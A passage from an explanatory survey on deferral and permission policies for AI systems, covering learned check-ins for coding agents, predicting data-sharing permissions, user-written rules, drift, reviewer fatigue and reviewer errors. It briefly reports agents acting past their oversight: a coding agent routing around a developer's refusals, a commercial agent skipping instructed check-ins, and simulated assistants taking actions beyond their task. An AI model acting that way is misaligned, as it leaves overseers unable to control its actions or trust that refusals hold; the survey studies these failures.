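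| | b | w | Score for an API change | Outcome next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | 0.20 | −2.00 | 0.14 | Ask |
| After an approval | 0.63 | −1.57 | 0.28 | Go ahead and flag |
| After a denial | 0.13 | −2.07 | 0.13 | Ask |

The approval changes the weights six times as much as the denial, because the policy had predicted a denial. This is normal for logistic regression, and it lets the policy adapt quickly when it has been too cautious. But Hedwig's score-based check-ins happen only when the score is below 0.20, so an approval at one always changes the weights at least four times as much as a denial would.

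The approval also affects other kinds of action, because b applies to all of them. Another action that scored 0.14 for a different reason would now score just over 0.20, so Hedwig would no longer ask about it either. A smaller η would make both effects more gradual.

Once an action goes ahead without a check-in, the developer no longer has to make a decision about it, so the selective-feedback failure can occur here too. Hedwig lets the developer withdraw trust from a topic, such as API changes, without erasing everything else it has learned, but this helps only if the developer notices the problem.

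An approval may also not express a preference at all. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, and warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline. Hedwig records how carefully a developer reviews a change, which could in principle help identify such approvals, but Shukla and colleagues did not test this.

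### A test with eleven operations

Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two small programming tasks with 11 write operations in total. They invented two developers, one cautious and one permissive, and wrote 20 past decisions for each. They trained the regression on these decisions three times over. They compared Hedwig with Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, which was given written instructions describing the same preferences. Another language model judged which operations needed a check-in.

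| Developer and system | Check-ins | Needed check-ins made | Needless check-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, Hedwig | 6 | 4 of 4 | 2 |
| Cautious, Claude Code | 2 | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| Permissive, Hedwig | 4 | None needed | 4 |
| Permissive, Claude Code | 0 | None needed | 0 |

For the cautious developer, Hedwig made all the needed check-ins (a recall of 1.00), while Claude Code made half of them (0.50). The two that Claude Code missed were changes to function signatures, which its instructions explicitly told it to ask about. This supports enforcing check-ins outside the language model, since the model may not follow its instructions.

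The evidence that Hedwig learned the developers' preferences is weaker. Hedwig checked in six times with one developer history and four times with a very different one. By design, it keeps some check-ins for everyone, including those for API changes. It also automatically relaxes some checks for any developer who has approved at least 90% of past actions, as the permissive developer had, so the test doesn't show how much of this small difference came from the regression. Each condition ran only once, and no real developers took part.

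The learned weights are also hard to interpret, so a developer who inspects them may not be able to tell what the policy has learned. In a separate exercise with 15 decisions per developer, the weight on risky types of change rose by 0.24 for the cautious developer and fell by 0.33 for the permissive one. Shukla and colleagues state that a positive change pushes towards automatic approval, so both shifts are the opposite of what the developers' preferences suggest. This may be because the features overlap, since the number of earlier denials carries some of the same information.

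### Choosing how to help instead of whether to ask

When Hedwig asks its developer for a decision, the developer always decides in the same way. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes Modiste, a tool that instead learns what kind of help a person needs. The person makes every decision, but Modiste chooses for each case whether they decide alone or with support, such as a language model's prediction or the consensus of several experts.

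Modiste starts with no information about the person and uses a contextual bandit to learn from whether their final answers are right, so it needs the correct answer after each case. It can learn that someone does well alone on one topic but needs help on another. It could not learn this from approvals, because a person may be happy to accept help that makes their answers worse.

Bhatt and colleagues tested Modiste with real and simulated people on image and language tasks. Personalising is worthwhile only if different forms of support work best in different cases. Otherwise, a fixed policy that gives everybody the same support does just as well without having to learn. Modiste receives only bandit feedback, since a person who has seen the model's prediction cannot show how they would have answered without it.

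### Predicting permissions from past decisions

When there is no correct answer to learn from, a system can try to predict what the person would decide. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* for an AI assistant that needs personal data, such as a passport number to book a flight. They asked 205 people to answer imagined requests in one of four ways: always share, share but ask next time, refuse but ask next time, or never share.

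Their predictor gives a language model the person's earlier decisions, along with details such as their age group and attitude to privacy. It also compares the person with others who made similar decisions and adds the predictions from that comparison if their confidence is high enough. The language model needs no retraining because new decisions can go straight into its prompt.

| Earlier requests available for each person | Accuracy |
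|---|---|
| None | 66.9% |
| 1 to 4 | 77.7% |
| 4 to 16 | 85.1% |

People allowed sharing in 69.3% of the decisions used for testing, so always predicting "allow" would have been slightly more accurate than the predictor with no history. With a few past decisions, the predictor was clearly better than that rule. With the full history, it still would have shared data in 15% of the cases where the person had refused.

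The predictor also outputs a confidence estimate. When it acted only on its most confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it covered just 25.9% of requests and left the rest to the person. This is itself a deferral policy, and it would prevent far fewer interruptions than the overall accuracy suggests.

The test also left out the requests that matter most for deferral. Wu and colleagues used only "always share" and "never share" answers, about 45% of responses on average. In the rest, people wanted the assistant to ask again next time. The predictor therefore learned only from settled decisions, and its accuracy does not show whether it can recognise when people want to be asked.

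Accuracy also varied widely between people, averaging 97.6% for the most predictable fifth and 69.7% for the least predictable fifth. It was 49% for one person who shared freely in some areas of life and refused in others. Each person gave all their answers in one session of about 18 minutes, so the study does not show whether preferences stay the same over months.

Even a perfect predictor would copy people's mistakes. Wu and colleagues included some requests for data that the task didn't need. When participants wrongly believed the data was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time. A system trained on these decisions will learn to share too much, and its measured accuracy will rise as it does.

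### Rules written in advance

Asking people for rules might avoid this problem, because they can think about what they want before an agent makes a request. Yan (2026) tested this idea in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying access to an airport lounge.

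One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, a language model let some actions through and passed the rest to the person, including all seven that went too far. The third group first wrote an "allow", "ask" or "never" rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
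|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Share of excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests for approval | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent, in seconds | 142 | 120 | 129 |

People who wrote rules blocked the fewest excessive actions. After adjustment, their blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than with approving every action and 14.5 points lower than with automated review, but only the first difference remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Writing rules reduced the number of requests but did not reliably save time.

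Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, so most rules left the decision until an action came up. The "ask" rules referred 199 excessive actions to participants, who approved 133 of them. The "allow" rules let only 15 excessive actions go ahead automatically, and the "never" rules blocked 31.

It is unclear why this group approved so many requests. People who chose "never" for a category received no requests about it, so those who did receive them may have been more willing to say yes. But this cannot explain the lower overall blocking rate, which also counts the actions that "never" rules stopped. Yan recruited some members of this group later, without random assignment, but found a similar gap among the randomly assigned participants.

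A person may welcome an action that goes beyond the assigned task, such as an offer of travel insurance they never asked for. Yan therefore separates what the task requires from what the person prefers, and the study's main measure concerns only the task. Outcomes under written rules did not match people's earlier stated preferences more closely than outcomes under automated review.

The categories were also broad. Before the simulated day, participants said what they would want in two example situations from each category. Their two answers differed in 66 cases, and 53 of those led to an "ask" rule, which is reasonable when neither "allow" nor "never" fits both examples. But every private-information request in the simulation went beyond the task, so "never" would have blocked them all without blocking anything the task needed. Only 10 of 35 participants chose "never", since they had to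 write the rule without knowing this.

Past decisions and written rules therefore have different weaknesses. Decisions are specific, but they include mistakes, and the policy has to infer how broadly each one applies. A decisive rule makes the person's intention clear, but most people were unwilling to write one for a whole category. An "ask" rule adds little new information, because the policy receives the same approvals and denials it would have received without the rule.

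### Turning decisions into rules

Yan suggests combining the two. If a user repeatedly approves messages to the same recipient, the system could propose a rule that allows messages to that recipient but still requires approval for new ones. The rule would take effect only if the user confirms it. The past decisions make the rule specific, and the confirmation lets the user reject a pattern that arose from careless approvals.

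It is hard to decide how far to generalise from a single decision. Janus, a permission assistant that Yan discusses, turns one decision into a broader rule, but tests with simulated users showed that a rule that suits one case may not fit a later one. Denials are hard to generalise from too. One developer whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued a different way. The developer could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. If a user refuses to let an agent open a password file, the record of that denial doesn't show whether the user meant "don't open this file" or "don't do anything that needs my password".

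A system also has to recognise which actions a rule covers. Yan built a classifier that uses a language model to sort an agent's tools into categories from their names and descriptions. In a simulation of "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools in the forbidden category. Asking the user about uncertain classifications reduced this to 11%, but increased needless interruptions from 4% to 7% of the tools outside the category.

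Hedwig handles part of this problem by showing the developer how it has interpreted a new rule before saving it. In a demonstration, it turned a ban on writing to a folder into a hard constraint, which takes no judgement to enforce. It treated a request to avoid creating new files "unless clearly necessary" as guidance for the language model, which still has to decide what counts as necessary.

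## Changes over time in reviewers, models and cases

Written rules and past decisions reflect the conditions in which people made them, and those conditions change. The mix of cases can shift, a vendor can replace the model, and reviewers can tire or hand over to colleagues. These three changes come from outside the policy and call for different responses, but they can look the same in its records. The learned policy can also drift by itself, for example towards fewer reviews.

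### What each change does to the threshold

The policy should defer when h < q − c_r/c_e, where h is the model's accuracy, q is the reviewer's accuracy, c_r is the cost of a review and c_e is the cost of an error. A new model changes h, and reviewer fatigue changes q, which shifts the threshold q − c_r/c_e.

A shift in the case mix can change a group's average accuracy even when neither the model's nor the reviewers' accuracy changes on any individual question. Suppose the model answers 90% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones correctly, and both kinds fall under the same confidence level. If 70% of the questions are easy, the model's average accuracy is 81% and the policy accepts its answers. If the easy share falls to 40%, the average is 72% and the policy should defer. Keeping separate records for easy and hard questions would avoid this problem, and the shift would then affect only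 the reviewers' workload.

A new model can change the accuracy at every confidence level at once. If labels come only from reviews, the policy can detect an improvement in cases it defers but not a decline in cases it accepts. Suppose the old model was right in 70% of 200 reviews and the new one is right 85% of the time. The policy is still deferring these cases, so labels keep arriving, and a plain average reaches 75% after 100 more reviews. If the accuracy instead falls from 85% to 70%, the policy is accepting the cases without review, so no labels arrive to show the drop.

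An organisation that knows when its model was upgraded can test the new model without waiting for new reviews. The reviewers' answers to old cases are still valid, so it can run the new model on those cases and count how often it is right. Most of these will be cases that the old policy deferred, so the result gives little evidence about the kinds of case where the policy accepted the model's answer. However, LLM providers sometimes change the quality of a model without telling customers, as Taberner-Miller (2026) points out in *ParetoBandit*.

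Changes in reviewers can distort the policy more seriously, because they alter the labels as well as the threshold. If a perfect reviewer starts to err at random on one case in ten, and never makes the same mistake as the model, a model that is right 80% of the time will appear to be right only 72% of the time, as in the earlier example of a biased reviewer. The policy will then start deferring to the reviewer even though the reviewer has become less useful.

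| Cause of a fall in recorded accuracy to 72% | Model's true accuracy | Correct threshold | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder cases | 72% | 75% | Defer |
| A worse model | 72% | 75% | Defer |
| A reviewer who errs on 10% of cases | 80% | 65% | Accept |

Distinguishing these causes requires evidence beyond the record of agreements, such as the model's version history, the features of the cases, true outcomes or a second reviewer's answers.

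### Forgetting old reviews

The simplest way to follow a change is to give old reviews less influence. A sliding window keeps only the last τ reviews and takes their plain average. Discounting keeps every review but reduces its weight each time a new one arrives. If y is 1 when the review finds the model right and 0 otherwise, the policy updates two running totals:

S ← γS + y and N ← γN + 1.

Its estimate of the model's accuracy is S/N. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the latest review has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.99, and one from 100 reviews ago 0.37.

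Because the weights differ, the estimate is only as precise as a plain average of a limited number of reviews. This effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. In the long run it equals

(1 + γ)/(1 − γ),

which is 199 for γ = 0.99. At an accuracy of 80%, the standard error, or typical random error of the estimate, is √(0.8 × 0.2/199) = 0.028. After a sudden change, reviews from before it keep a share γⁿ of the total weight once n new reviews have arrived. That share falls to one half after log 0.5/log 0.99, or about 69, reviews.

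| Discount factor | Effective sample size | Standard error at 80% accuracy | Reviews needed to move halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 39 | 6.4 points | 14 |
| 0.99 | 199 | 2.8 points | 69 |
| 0.997 | 666 | 1.6 points | 231 |
| 0.999 | 1,999 | 0.9 points | 693 |

An accuracy estimate from the last 199 reviews has the same standard error as one with a discount factor of 0.99. After accuracy changes, the windowed estimate takes 100 reviews to move halfway to the new value. After 199 reviews, it no longer uses any from before the change, while the discounted estimate still gives the old accuracy a weight of 14%.

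The tolerable random error depends on how far the model's accuracy is from the threshold. If the model is right 80% of the time and the threshold is 75%, a factor of 0.95 gives a typical error larger than the 5-point gap, and the policy would defer needlessly about a fifth of the time. With a factor of 0.999, the policy almost never makes this mistake, but it needs about ten times as many reviews to respond to a real change as it does with a factor of 0.99.

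Forgetting also makes the selective-feedback failure more likely. If the model is 60% accurate at some level, a plain average may never rise high enough for the policy to accept that level, because the average settles as reviews accumulate. A discounted average keeps fluctuating, so a lucky streak will eventually carry it over the threshold. If the policy compares only the average with the threshold, it will then stop collecting labels. A cautious bound is therefore even more important for a policy that forgets.

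Past data may not help much in choosing the forgetting factor. Taberner-Miller notes that tuning for a single objective typically selects no forgetting. This makes sense if the data come from a stable period, when every old observation is still useful. The ParetoBandit settings are a compromise between performance in stable conditions and speed of adaptation.

### Evidence that ages between reviews

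If the discount applies only when a review arrives, the policy adapts most slowly for the cases that people check least. At γ = 0.99, the accuracy estimate for a type of case with 20 reviews a day moves halfway to the new value in three and a half days, while a type with one review a week takes 69 weeks. If the policy always accepts a type of case without review, its estimate never changes.

The alternative is to let evidence age with every case that arrives, whether or not anyone reviews it. Sliding-window UCB does this for bandits with a window of τ rounds. In the version given in *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015), the margin of error for an option is

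B√(ξ log(min(t, τ))/N),

where t is the current round, N counts how often the learner chose that option within the window, and B and ξ are constants. An option that the learner has neglected has a small N and a wide margin, so the learner eventually tries it again.

A deferral policy can apply the same idea to its lower bound on the model's accuracy. Suppose the model was right in all of 100 reviews at some level. With KL-PBD's bound for 100,000 rounds and a fixed threshold of 75%, the policy accepts as long as those reviews have a total weight of at least about 49, where a new review has a weight of 1. If the total shrinks by 0.01% with each new case at any level, it falls to 49 after about 7,200 cases, and the policy starts requesting reviews again.

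Because the weight keeps shrinking, the policy needs new reviews indefinitely. Keeping the weight at 49 takes about one review per 200 cases overall, which is a tenth of the cases at a level that receives one case in twenty. If the weight shrinks ten times as fast, the policy has to send nearly every case at that level for review. The guarantees that Saketos and colleagues proved for KL-PBD assume constant accuracies, so they don't cover this variant.

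ParetoBandit also gives older evidence less weight with every request. It sends each request to one of several LLMs with very different prices and learns from the quality of the answers. If a model receives no requests for a while, its margin of error grows, up to 14 times its original size. In one simulation, the quality of one model fell by 18% while its price stayed the same, and its share of requests fell from 71% to 50%. When the quality returned, the share rose only to 54% over the next 608 requests, so the router responded more slowly to the recovery than to the decline.

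The same experiments show a drawback of forgetting. At the tightest budget, a version that forgot but had no active budget control spent 2.6 times its limit before anything had changed, while a version that never forgot spent 1.07 times. Forgetting keeps the margins wide, so expensive options continue to seem worth another try. A deferral policy that forgets would similarly send more cases for review. The rewards in these tests came from an LLM judge, and Taberner-Miller lists the noise and sparsity of human feedback as untested.

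### Detecting a change and starting again

Discounting discards useful evidence even when nothing has changed. A change detector instead keeps all the evidence until it detects signs of a change, then restarts the learner.

One common detector, the generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) test, considers every way of splitting the record into an earlier and a later part. If the earlier part has n₁ reviews with average accuracy ĥ₁, the later part has n₂ with average ĥ₂, and the overall average is ĥ, the evidence for a change at that point is

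n₁ · kl(ĥ₁, ĥ) + n₂ · kl(ĥ₂, ĥ),

where kl is the same divergence as in KL-PBD. The detector raises an alarm if this exceeds a limit for any split. Suppose the limit is 11.5 and the model's accuracy falls from 90% to 60%. With a very long earlier record, the alarm comes after about 37 reviews. With only 100 earlier reviews it takes about 80, because the old accuracy is itself uncertain. A lower limit reacts sooner but raises more false alarms.

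A detector can only use the observations it gets. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008) proves that a policy whose regret grows only logarithmically in a stable environment must have regret of order at least T/log T when sudden changes can occur, because it tries inferior options only about log T times in T rounds. Over 100,000 rounds, that means 11 or 12 trials, which if spread out leave gaps of more than 8,000 rounds in which an option could become the best one undetected. Policies with logarithmic regret in stable conditions are therefore a poor choice when conditions may change.

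*Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2025) solves this with forced exploration. The procedure combines a standard bandit algorithm with a change detector. At regular intervals, it tries every option once, whatever the bandit algorithm recommends. If the detector finds a change in any option's rewards, the procedure discards the history of all options and starts again.

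The right amount of forced exploration depends on how often changes occur. Suppose a policy accepts a type of case on which the model is 90% accurate, but forces a review of 2.5% of these cases. If the accuracy falls to 60%, collecting 37 reviews takes about 1,480 cases. With the running example's costs, accepting those cases adds a loss of about 222. Over 100,000 cases, the forced reviews add about 375 more. Doubling the review rate halves the loss from accepting cases after the change and doubles the loss from forced reviews. The best review rate and the total loss at that rate both grow with the square root of the number of changes.

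In general, with A options and N changes over T rounds, the regret of Huang and colleagues' procedure is at most of order √(A·N·T·log T), and no algorithm can guarantee an order lower than √(A·N·T). The upper bound assumes that changes are far enough apart for the detector to find each one, but the procedure still did well in simulations that broke this assumption.

Sliding windows and discounting also come close to the best possible growth in regret under sudden changes, but their settings depend on how many changes are expected. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) shows that no window length lets sliding-window UCB match the best possible growth, even if at most one change can occur. A window short enough to drop misleading evidence soon after a change also discards useful evidence the rest of the time.

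A change detector with strong theoretical guarantees can still fail in practice. Huang and colleagues cite an analysis of MASTER, a general-purpose method with such guarantees, which found that its test for changes never triggers in runs shorter than about 143 billion rounds.

Completely restarting a deferral policy makes sense after a model upgrade, which may affect every level, but is wasteful when only one type of case has changed. Huang and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which resetting only some options had no clear advantage without prior knowledge of the change, but an organisation may well have that knowledge. False alarms are also harmful when reviewers are scarce, because each one sends the policy back to a cold start.

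### Updating only after an alarm

Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, use a detector to decide when to ask for labels at all. PACT screens security alerts. A model gives each alert a score, and alerts above a threshold go to an analyst, so a false positive is a needless review. The model stays fixed until a detector called ADWIN raises an alarm. ADWIN splits recent scores into an older window W₁ and a newer one W₂, and raises the alarm when

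|mean(W₁) − mean(W₂)| > ε,

where ε depends on the window sizes and the chosen confidence level.

After an alarm, PACT sends an analyst a small batch of recent alerts to label. Half are the alerts closest to the threshold, and half are the ones with the highest scores. Once it has at least 32 labels, it adds a few decision trees to the model, then sends no new batches during the next 2,000 alerts.

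| | AIT-ADS | BOTSv1 |
|---|---|---|
| False positives per million harmless events, fixed model | 9,532 | 27,023 |
| The same, PACT | 5,467 | 21,271 |
| Attacks missed, fixed model | 41 | 3,280 |
| Attacks missed, PACT | 45 | 3,280 |
| Labels requested by PACT | 532 | 382 |

False positives fell by 43% on one dataset and 21% on the other. A version that updated at regular intervals used 2,000 labels and did no better than the fixed model on AIT-ADS. On BOTSv1, it produced more than ten times as many false positives as the fixed model.

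PACT improved results on AIT-ADS, but the share of attacks detected, averaged over all stretches of the stream that contained an attack, fell from 82% to 72%. The total number of missed attacks doesn't show this drop. On BOTSv1, the number of missed attacks stayed the same because most updates happened outside the single 47-minute attack.

A change detector can show when to update a model, but an update from a few dozen badly chosen labels can do more damage than the change it responds to. When Ndichu and colleagues kept the detector but chose the alerts to label at random, the updated model flagged almost every harmless event on BOTSv1. A lack of attacks in the labelled batches was not the cause, since 45% of the labels were attacks.

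ADWIN needs no labels here, so it can detect changes in cases that nobody reviews. But it reacts only to changes in the model's scores. A new case mix will usually shift them, and a new model may too. ADWIN will raise no alarm if the model becomes less accurate but stays just as confident, or if a reviewer gets worse, because the reviewer doesn't affect the scores. An attack can also shift the scores while the model is working well. Ndichu and colleagues therefore describe the alarm as a sign that the scores have shifted, not as proof that the model has become outdated.

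### How reviewers tire

Reviewer accuracy can change too quickly for forgetting old reviews to help. If a reviewer is alert at nine and tired by noon, an estimate that needs 69 reviews to move halfway to the new accuracy may always be out of date. But fatigue is partly predictable, so a policy can learn its pattern in advance.

The evidence that reviewers' accuracy varies over the day and week is uneven. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 117,402 radiology reports that compared residents' drafts with the final versions approved by senior staff. Similarity fell over the working day, with a partial recovery around midday that was smaller towards the end of the week. Similarity is only an indirect measure of accuracy, since senior staff may rewrite a correct draft.

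Mou and colleagues also looked for fatigue among 2,571 people who each labelled 200 small images for the CIFAR-10H dataset. For 18 of them, accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second half of the session. Nine of those 18 had passed the dataset's attention checks. Large declines therefore happen even in a short, easy task, but in fewer than 1% of people.

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, make the reviewer's accuracy depend on how many cases the reviewer has handled in the session. It first rises during a warm-up. After ρ cases, once the warm-up is over, it is

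w_base + (w_peak − w_base)/(1 + exp(k(ρ − m))),

where w_peak and w_base are the highest and lowest accuracies, m is the point halfway down and k sets the steepness of the decline. In one of their example curves, the accuracy peaks near 100% and falls towards 70%. For a session of 100 cases, the halfway point comes after 37.5 reviews.

With the running costs, reviewing the output of a model that is right 65% of the time is worthwhile only while the reviewer's accuracy exceeds 90%. On this curve, that holds for about the first 31 reviews. Each deferral makes the reviewer less accurate on every later case, so a policy based only on the reviewer's current accuracy may use up those 31 reviews on borderline cases and have none left for harder ones.

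FALCON, a method from Zhang and colleagues, learns to ration reviews over a whole session. It uses reinforcement learning with upper and lower limits on the number of deferrals. On four image datasets, it was more accurate than four earlier methods at every level of deferral. The policy tracks reviewer fatigue by counting its own deferrals, so it doesn't need labels to do this.

FALCON depends on the assumed curve. All the reviewers were simulated, with curves of the same general shape in training and testing. On one dataset their accuracy could fall as low as 40%, while the model's was 65%. The simulation also leaves out short breaks and assumes a tired reviewer is equally likely to err on easy and hard cases.

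### A deferral policy that follows the reviewer's record

Mou and colleagues' method, EDA-L2D, doesn't assume a particular curve. It adds a recurrent network to the part of the system that decides whether to defer. A recurrent network processes cases in order and keeps an internal summary of earlier ones. For each new case, the network receives its features and whether the reviewer's last checked answer was right. If the policy did not defer the previous case, the network reuses the last result it has.

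The network learns its weights offline, from sequences that include the right answer and the reviewer's answer for every case. In use, only the internal summary changes. This lets the policy respond within a few cases, but only in ways it learned during training.

The main test used the CIFAR-10 image dataset and simulated reviewers whose accuracy followed the records of three of the 18 declining CIFAR-10H annotators. The comparison policy learned a single deferral rule for the whole session.

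| Pattern in the annotator's accuracy | Fixed rule | EDA-L2D | EDA-L2D without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp decline late in the session | 90.4% | 93.7% | 93.3% |
| Temporary lapse | 91.5% | 93.7% | 93.6% |
| Gradual decline and partial recovery | 93.9% | 94.8% | 94.8% |

EDA-L2D improved accuracy by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points. Most of this gain came from knowing when in a session the reviewer tends to get worse. Feedback on the reviewer's answers added at most 0.36 points, and a delay of up to ten cases reduced this to 0.15. Delay did more harm than recording 30% of the results wrongly, presumably because the reviewer's accuracy had changed by the time the results arrived.

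Feedback helped more when the reviewer departed from the learned pattern. Mou and colleagues lowered the simulated reviewers' accuracy by 15 points for five cases in a row. During those cases, feedback added between 0.20 and 0.58 points. The advantage over the fixed rule still shrank for all three annotators, in one case from 0.9 points to 0.15, so feedback did not fully make up for the outdated pattern.

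A learned pattern can also make results worse. EDA-L2D did 1.6 points worse than the fixed rule for one annotator when the session ran ten cases longer than in training and the reviewer's accuracy was ten points lower than expected. A simpler version, with a separate deferral rule for each position in the session, did better than the fixed rule in all of these longer sessions. It also matched the recurrent network in the main test, so an organisation with regular shifts may not need the more complex method.

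Mou and colleagues also replayed the annotators' real answers. The gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the smallest was indistinguishable from zero with only 200 answers per person.

In a second test, the system looked for 14 kinds of finding in chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset. AUROC, the probability that an X-ray with the finding gets a higher score than one without it, rose from 0.792 with the fixed rule to 0.836 with EDA-L2D. Mou and colleagues had the simulated radiologist follow the weekly pattern from the study of residents' reports, but with much larger swings, because realistic fatigue was too small to change any deferral decision over the week.

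Under the cost rule, changes in the reviewer's accuracy matter only if they move the deferral threshold past the model's accuracy on some cases. If the reviewer is always much better or always worse than the model, a fixed rule makes the same decisions as one that tracks these changes. Tracking reviewer fatigue is most useful when the reviewer and the model are close in accuracy, which is also when a wrong decision does the least harm.

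A policy that sends a tired reviewer few cases also collects little feedback that could show the reviewer has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case to that reviewer to check.

### Learning about reviewers who were not consulted

One review sometimes provides evidence about several reviewers. If two doctors trained together and rely on the same guidelines, a surprising answer from one changes what the policy should expect from the other. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses such connections to track change with fewer consultations. Its method, L2D-SLDS, forecasts a quantity such as tomorrow's temperature and decides each time whether to request an expert's forecast.

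L2D-SLDS assumes that three hidden variables determine how the experts' forecasts change. A shared state affects all the experts, a private state affects only one, and a regime, such as normal or unusual demand, determines how both kinds of state evolve. The method learns these relationships from an archive of every available expert's past forecasts and the true outcomes. In use, it receives the outcome each time but only the forecast it requested.

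Suppose the policy consults expert k, whose forecast d_k differs from the expected value μ_k. Within a regime, its expectation for another expert ℓ changes from μ_ℓ to

μ_ℓ + (σ_ℓk/σ_kk)(d_k − μ_k),

and its uncertainty about that expert, measured as a variance, falls from σ_ℓℓ to

σ_ℓℓ − σ_ℓk²/σ_kk.

Here σ_kk is the variance of expert k's forecast and σ_ℓk is the covariance between the two forecasts. If both variances are 4 and the correlation is 0.8, the covariance is 3.2. A forecast from k that is 3 degrees higher than expected then raises the expectation for ℓ by 2.4 degrees and reduces ℓ's variance from 4 to 1.44. The method rescales the forecasts before applying these formulas, but this example skips that step. If the correlation is zero, k's forecast changes neither the expectation nor the variance for ℓ. The same update applies to an expert who is away, so the policy doesn't have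 to start over when that person returns.

L2D-SLDS always takes the option with the lowest expected squared error plus fee, without exploring. Montreuil and colleagues prove that its regret can still be of order √T, with no extra term for the number of times the best expert changes, under either of two sets of conditions. The first requires an exactly correct model among the candidates and outcomes that reveal how the options differ in squared error plus fee. The second requires very accurate candidates and an archive that rules out the inaccurate ones. The fitted model's regimes and relationships stay fixed after training, so neither guarantee covers a kind of change that the model does not describe well.

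They compared the method with eight bandit algorithms on three datasets. The table includes plain LinUCB, which applies upper confidence bounds to a linear model, and three versions designed for changing conditions.

| Average cost | Delhi | Jena | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2D-SLDS | 0.954 | 2.502 | 2.321 |
| Best of the eight bandits | 0.966 | 2.768 | 2.360 |
| LinUCB | 0.966 | 2.814 | 2.394 |
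| LinUCB with discounting | 1.127 | 2.899 | 2.382 |
| LinUCB with a CUSUM change detector | 0.981 | 3.030 | 2.458 |
| LinUCB with a GLR change detector | 0.990 | 2.865 | 2.473 |

L2D-SLDS had the lowest cost in all three places, by 9.6% in Jena and by less than 2% in Delhi and Melbourne. In Delhi, it consulted an expert on only 8 of 472 occasions. In Jena and Melbourne, consultation was free and it always consulted someone, so the gain there came from choosing the right expert.

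The three adaptive versions of LinUCB did worse than the plain version in eight of nine comparisons. They had the same archive as L2D-SLDS, and Montreuil and colleagues tuned all of them on held-out data. Discounting and restarts reduce the evidence behind each decision, which seems to have hurt more than following changes helped on these datasets. An organisation should check that a method for handling drift beats plain averaging on its own data before adopting it.

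The experts in these tests were statistical forecasting models, which are easier to describe with fixed equations than people are. The method also needs the true outcome after every decision, so it could suit demand forecasting but not the medical questions in the running example.

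## Random errors and systematic bias in human corrections

Even a reviewer who never changes can mislead a deferral policy. Some mistakes are random errors, such as pressing the wrong button. Others come from a systematic bias, which pushes judgments in one direction on certain kinds of cases, as when a reviewer rejects every answer that cites an unfamiliar source. Random errors in right-or-wrong judgments usually don't cancel out over many reviews, but they are easier to correct than a systematic bias.

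### How reviewers' errors change the measured error rate

Suppose reviewers overturn a share a of the model's right answers and miss a share b of its wrong ones. If the model is right with probability h, its measured error rate is

a·h + (1 − b)(1 − h).

As shares of all reviewed answers, a·h is the right answers that reviewers overturned, and (1 − b)(1 − h) is the wrong answers they caught. Their sum is the measured error rate, which equals the true error rate, 1 − h, if a and b are both zero. With the running costs, a policy that treats every review as correct defers whenever the measured error rate is above 0.25.

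| | Misrecorded results | Over-strict reviewers | Hasty approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers overturned (a) | 10% | 15% | None |
| Wrong answers missed (b) | 10% | None | 50% |
| Measured error rate | 26% | 27.75% | 20% |
| What the policy does | Defers | Defers | Accepts |
| Cost of accepting (the true error rate) | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Cost of deferring | 0.25 | 0.3775 | 0.25 |
| Loss per case from the wrong choice | 0.05 | 0.2275 | 0.15 |

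In the misrecording example, the reviewers are always right, but 10% of their results are recorded the wrong way round. The model is right 80% of the time, so the policy should accept its answers. The measured error rate is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26, so the policy defers instead. The model gives more right answers than wrong ones, so more right answers are recorded as wrong than the reverse, and the mistakes don't cancel. At this misrecording rate, the policy defers needlessly whenever the model's accuracy is between 75% and about 81%.

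Over-strict reviewers do more damage. They correct every wrong answer but also replace 15% of the right ones with wrong ones. If the model is right 85% of the time, review lowers the error rate only from 15% to 12.75%. Adding the loss of 0.25 for each review brings the expected loss from deferring to 0.3775 per case, about two and a half times the 0.15 from accepting the model's answer.

Hasty approvals cause the opposite mistake. The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier example where a policy counted silence as approval. The model is right 60% of the time, and the policy learns from users who click "approve" or "reject" but overlook half the wrong answers. The policy then accepts the model's answers, even though deferring would send them to a specialist who catches every wrong one.

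### When missed errors do not mislead the rule

Errors that reviewers miss don't lead to wrong deferral decisions if the same reviewers also handle the deferred cases and are equally careless with them. Suppose they miss half the wrong answers and never overturn a right one. If the model is right 60% of the time, deferring has an expected loss of 0.45, made up of 0.25 for the review and 0.20 for the errors that get through. Accepting has an expected loss of 0.40, so the policy is right to accept.

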